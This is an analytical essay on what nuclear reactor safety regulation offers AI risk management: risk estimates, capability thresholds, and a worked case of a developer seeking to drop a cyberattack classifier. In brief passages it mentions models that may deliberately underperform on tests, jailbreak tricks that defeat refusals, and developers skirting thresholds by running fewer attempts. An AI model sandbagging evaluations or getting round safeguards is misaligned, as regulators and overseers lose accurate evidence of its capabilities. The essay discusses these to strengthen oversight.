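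Many researchers look to nuclear reactors for guidance on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists PRA, redundant defenses and safety buffers among the tools that could be applied to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the industry most like AI in its potential for catastrophe. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects methods for systems that use language models. Most of these methods, such as layered defenses, need no probabilities. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that papers drawing on domestic reactor safety regulation are fairly new and mostly optimistic.

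*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and naval submarines and finds both deterministic and probabilistic analysis in all five. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rare such a failure is. The U.S. Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies submarines against flooding only on verifiable evidence, which excludes risk estimates.

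Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix of minimum rules and risk estimates for AI, and argue that the probability of the worst harms "must be zero". Nuclear rules never achieved zero probability. For example, the Davis-Besse plant met its cooling requirement on paper, but its sump could have clogged.

### How researchers estimate AI risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why reactor PRA does not carry over directly to AI models. Engineers cannot divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power system. A model can also fail in ways its developers never listed, for instance by pursuing a goal by an unexpected route. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a model to analyzing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

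The method Touzet and colleagues describe keeps the causal chains of a probabilistic risk assessment but replaces most of the failure data with structured judgment. Assessors multiply the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁴. Assessors then put the result in a broad band, such as one covering a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

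Broad bands suit the limited data and are good enough to rank risks, but they work poorly for judging relief from a rule. If an estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, doubling the risk leaves it in the same band about 70 percent of the time. The NRC's limits on changes to a typical plant correspond to risk increases of only 2 to 20 percent, which would change the band even less often.

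An earlier proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), gave risk estimates a less direct role. A risk threshold limits estimated harm, for example by capping how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage. A capability threshold triggers extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous in a test. The paper advised companies to start from a risk threshold, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk past the threshold. Companies would then act mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

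Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, which is close to the NRC's 1999 definition of "risk-informed". They cite American nuclear regulators as a rare case of this indirect use. Their description fits the 1986 safety goals well but omits the more direct use of numerical limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

The European Union took a similar approach in July 2025 in a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer defines measurable risk tiers by what its models can do, and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the one the current model has reached. The developer must leave a safety margin for tests that miss a capability, for improvements after the assessment, and for safeguards that people get around.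 It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

The developer writes these criteria itself, whereas the NRC set the benchmarks for core damage and large early releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies apply their thresholds inconsistently and often leave out safety margins.

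Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to estimate the risk of cyberattacks in dollars. They started from an estimated global cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. To bring that below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

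Anterola and colleagues had to assume how well access controls work, whereas reactor analysts have records of how often pumps fail. This is a bigger weakness than the tenfold range, since the uncertainty in a reactor's core damage frequency can span a factor of 100. They also did not reduce their estimate to account for defenders' use of AI, although 73 percent of the added harm came from phishing and other low-cost crimes, where they think defenders use AI most. The only result they are confident in is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. They found too little evidence to calculate a figure for biological weapons.

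### A developer asks to drop a safeguard

Suppose a law requires developers of capable models to run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack and blocks suspicious ones. A developer asks to switch it off because it slows the service and sometimes blocks legitimate security work. The developer argues that its model already refuses dangerous requests.

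The developer estimates that criminals make a million dangerous requests a year. The model refuses 99 percent, and the classifier stops 95 percent of the rest. One in 10,000 of the answers that get through leads to an attack that would not otherwise have succeeded, and each such attack costs $1 million.

| Expected harm per year | With the classifier | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's estimate | $50,000 | $1 million |
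| A new trick cuts refusals to 50 percent | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| The same trick, and one answer in 100 leads to an attack | $250 million | $5 billion |

Dropping the classifier adds slightly less than $1 million a year on the developer's figures, and 5,000 times as much in the last row. The classifier matters most when the refusals fail, just as a reactor's containment matters most when analysts are wrong about the risk of core damage.

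Regulatory Guide 1.174 would test the request against five principles.

**Compliance.** The developer must obey the current rules or openly ask for an exemption. That requirement is simple under the imagined law, but existing AI rules seldom mandate a particular safeguard. The European Commission's code mentions filtering only as an example. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's AI safety law, SB 53, penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a shared minimum, so a developer could rewrite the framework instead of seeking an exemption. The European code is stricter about protecting models from theft, requiring a developer that departs from the listed security measures to adopt others that achieve the same objectives.

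**Defense in depth.** The developer needs evidence that the protection left without the classifier is sufficient and that one trick would not defeat all of it. Testers can supply some of this evidence by attacking the model with the classifier on and off. Ziosi and colleagues report that a public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, so refusals alone look weak. The developer would have a better case for dropping the classifier if the tests showed that the same tricks nearly always fool it too. But nobody can test tricks that attackers have not yet invented.

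Engineers can measure the safety margin of fuel cladding because they can heat it in a laboratory until it breaks. Nobody knows the test score at which an AI model becomes dangerous, so a developer cannot measure how far below that point its model is. The score also depends on the tester's effort. Anterola and colleagues report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, models' results improved by up to 59 percent when testers let them process ten times as much text, with no sign of leveling off.

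To show that an increase in risk is small, the developer needs a limit to compare with its estimate, and no regulator has set one for a single model. The $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use comes from laws that define a catastrophe as a single incident, but their estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The result also depends on how often refusals will fail and how often an answer makes an attack succeed, and the developer has no measured values for either.

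The developer could promise to monitor for attacks, but criminals rarely disclose their tools, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. The classifier also counts dangerous requests, so switching it off would remove much of the evidence. Nuclear plant owners created a similar gap when they stopped reporting failures of low-ranked safety equipment to the NRC.

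A regulator applying these principles would refuse the request, but it could allow a trial. For a small share of users, the classifier would record what it flagged without blocking anything. Within weeks the trial would show how many dangerous answers the classifier had been stopping, though not how much harm such answers cause.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

| | Reactors | General-purpose AI models |
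| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure data | Decades of records on pumps, valves and generators | No separable parts with known failure rates |
| Operating experience | More than 20,000 reactor-years | Short, because new models keep replacing old ones |
| Agreed measure short of public harm | Core damage | None |
| Response to testing | Equipment does not adapt to the test | A model may deliberately underperform |
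| Deliberate misuse | PRAs generally leave out sabotage | A main source of the risk |
| Undoing a mistake | The NRC can order a shutdown | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

Core damage is a useful measure because it lies between a broken pump and a public disaster. Analysts can estimate its frequency without modeling the weather or an evacuation, and the NRC can count near misses. For AI, the closest equivalent is a capability score, but Touzet and colleagues point out that such scores are only inputs to a risk estimate. A model's score on a simulated attack does not account for who has access to the model, what they want, or how well their targets defend themselves.

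Operating experience also goes out of date faster for AI than for reactors. Anthropic's best models completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack in November 2025, 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April. A safety record for the November model would have been weak evidence about the April one. Touzet and colleagues add that risk estimates may become less useful if models routinely underperform on tests.

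### Which nuclear lessons still apply

**A low risk estimate alone should not justify removing a minimum protection.** Under the NRC's guide, a plant owner may not drop a main line of defense however low the estimated risk. The differences in the table make this rule more important for AI, because an AI estimate is more likely to omit something important. Deciding what the minimum should be is difficult. Touzet and colleagues argue that a fixed list of accidents, like the one reactor designers use, is unworkable for AI because models have too many uses, keep gaining new abilities, and can find ways around a rule, and because nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control.

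Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that avoids some of these problems. Any model that completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards, even if the dollar estimates changed. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as high-risk under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had never set a threshold for cyberattacks and had dropped the category from its policy in February, so the result triggered no commitment from the company. A minimum shared across companies would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

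A developer could avoid the proposed rule by running fewer attempts. The rule applies when the lower confidence limit on the success rate is above zero, which happens after any single success. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing every attempt if it gets 10, but only an 8 percent chance if it gets 50. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, and a regulator would need to make that number large.

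**Risk estimates can find gaps that new fixed rules then fill.** Risk estimates led the NRC to write its rules on failed shutdowns and station blackout, even though the estimates were rough. This lesson transfers best to AI, because finding a gap does not require an accurate estimate of total risk. Anterola and colleagues modeled a biological attack and found that most AI tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge. There are no agreed tests for the stages with the greatest potential consequences, which are turning a pathogen into a weapon and spreading it. A regulator could require such tests without knowing the overall probability of an attack. This would be harder if every new rule had to pass something like the NRC's backfit test, since nobody could calculate the benefit with much confidence.

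**Relaxation should be small, cumulative and monitored.** Of the nuclear lessons, this one applies least well to AI. Many of a PRA's errors cancel when analysts compare two versions of one plant, but a developer loses much of that benefit when it tests a safeguard on one model and drops it from the next. Monitoring also cannot correct a mistake after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers people need to run and modify it themselves.

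Cumulative limits are also hard to apply to AI because its risk builds up across companies, while the NRC can add up the changes at a single plant. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each developer measures its added risk against its competitors' models, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. If each release adds 5 percent to the risk from the models before it, the total doubles after about 15 releases. A regulator would need a fixed baseline and an industry-wide limit.

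**Rules can outlive the technology they were written for.** The NRC's shutdown rule refers to equipment that a gas-cooled reactor does not have. AI rules become outdated faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led work on the safety chapter of the European Commission's code had expected its duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Tests also become outdated. By mid-2026 the best models solved about 93 percent of one widely used set of hacking problems, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a measure.

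The drafting experts recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That may be too slow for a rule that names a test, given how much models improved between November 2025 and April 2026. An expiry date would force a review, but the rule could lapse if the regulator didn't act in time. The NRC's rule on aircraft crashes, for example, will lapse in 2027 unless the agency acts. An AI rule could instead stay in force until the regulator finishes reviewing it.

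### Are the estimates too weak to justify relief?

Skeptics of using risk estimates in AI regulation can make a good case from nuclear history. The NRC issued its guide to risk-informed changes only in 1998, more than two decades after the first full reactor risk study and with far better data than AI developers have. Developers also benefit from low risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

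But refusing all relief would keep safeguards that achieve little, including some, like the classifier in the example, that get in the way of people who defend networks. An estimate also does not have to be precise if the worst outcome is small, as Dana Powers of the ACRS argued about minor uses of nuclear materials. The European code applies similar reasoning to theft by exempting developers from its security commitments for any model that is less capable than one people can already download. Relief also seems reasonable when a developer replaces a safeguard with another that does the same job at least as well in the same tests. Neither argument supports removing an independent layer of protection from the most capable models.

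Some safeguards against biased estimates are available now. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that independent evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. NRC staff did not meet that standard when they treated the broken generators at Cook and Palo Verde differently under the same guidance.

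### Are fixed AI rules premature?

Others worry that governments will lock in the wrong rules. Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds partly because they leave developers free to find better safety measures as the technology changes. *Catastrophic Liability* warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". Even developers struggle to write clear limits for themselves. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to judge with confidence whether a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it expected to revise the wording.

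Early rules can still work if they specify a result and leave the means open. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 limits for emergency cooling have lasted more than 50 years, despite the dispute over the data at the time and the later findings about hydrogen. Waiting to set rules would not avoid the problem of immature methods, because release decisions would then depend more on developers' own risk estimates, which are less mature than their capability tests.

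The objection is strongest against a fixed list of accidents or a particular technical fix. It is weaker against basic duties, which do not require anyone to predict exactly how a model will fail. A regulator could require developers to test models before release, keep at least two independent layers of protection on the most capable ones, and report serious failures. The European code already calls for developers to give some outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

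Such duties would not show that a model is safe, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Someone would also have to enforce the duties. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing law lets a regulator enforce a shared minimum across companies, and suggest that the European code or a successor to California's law could eventually allow this.
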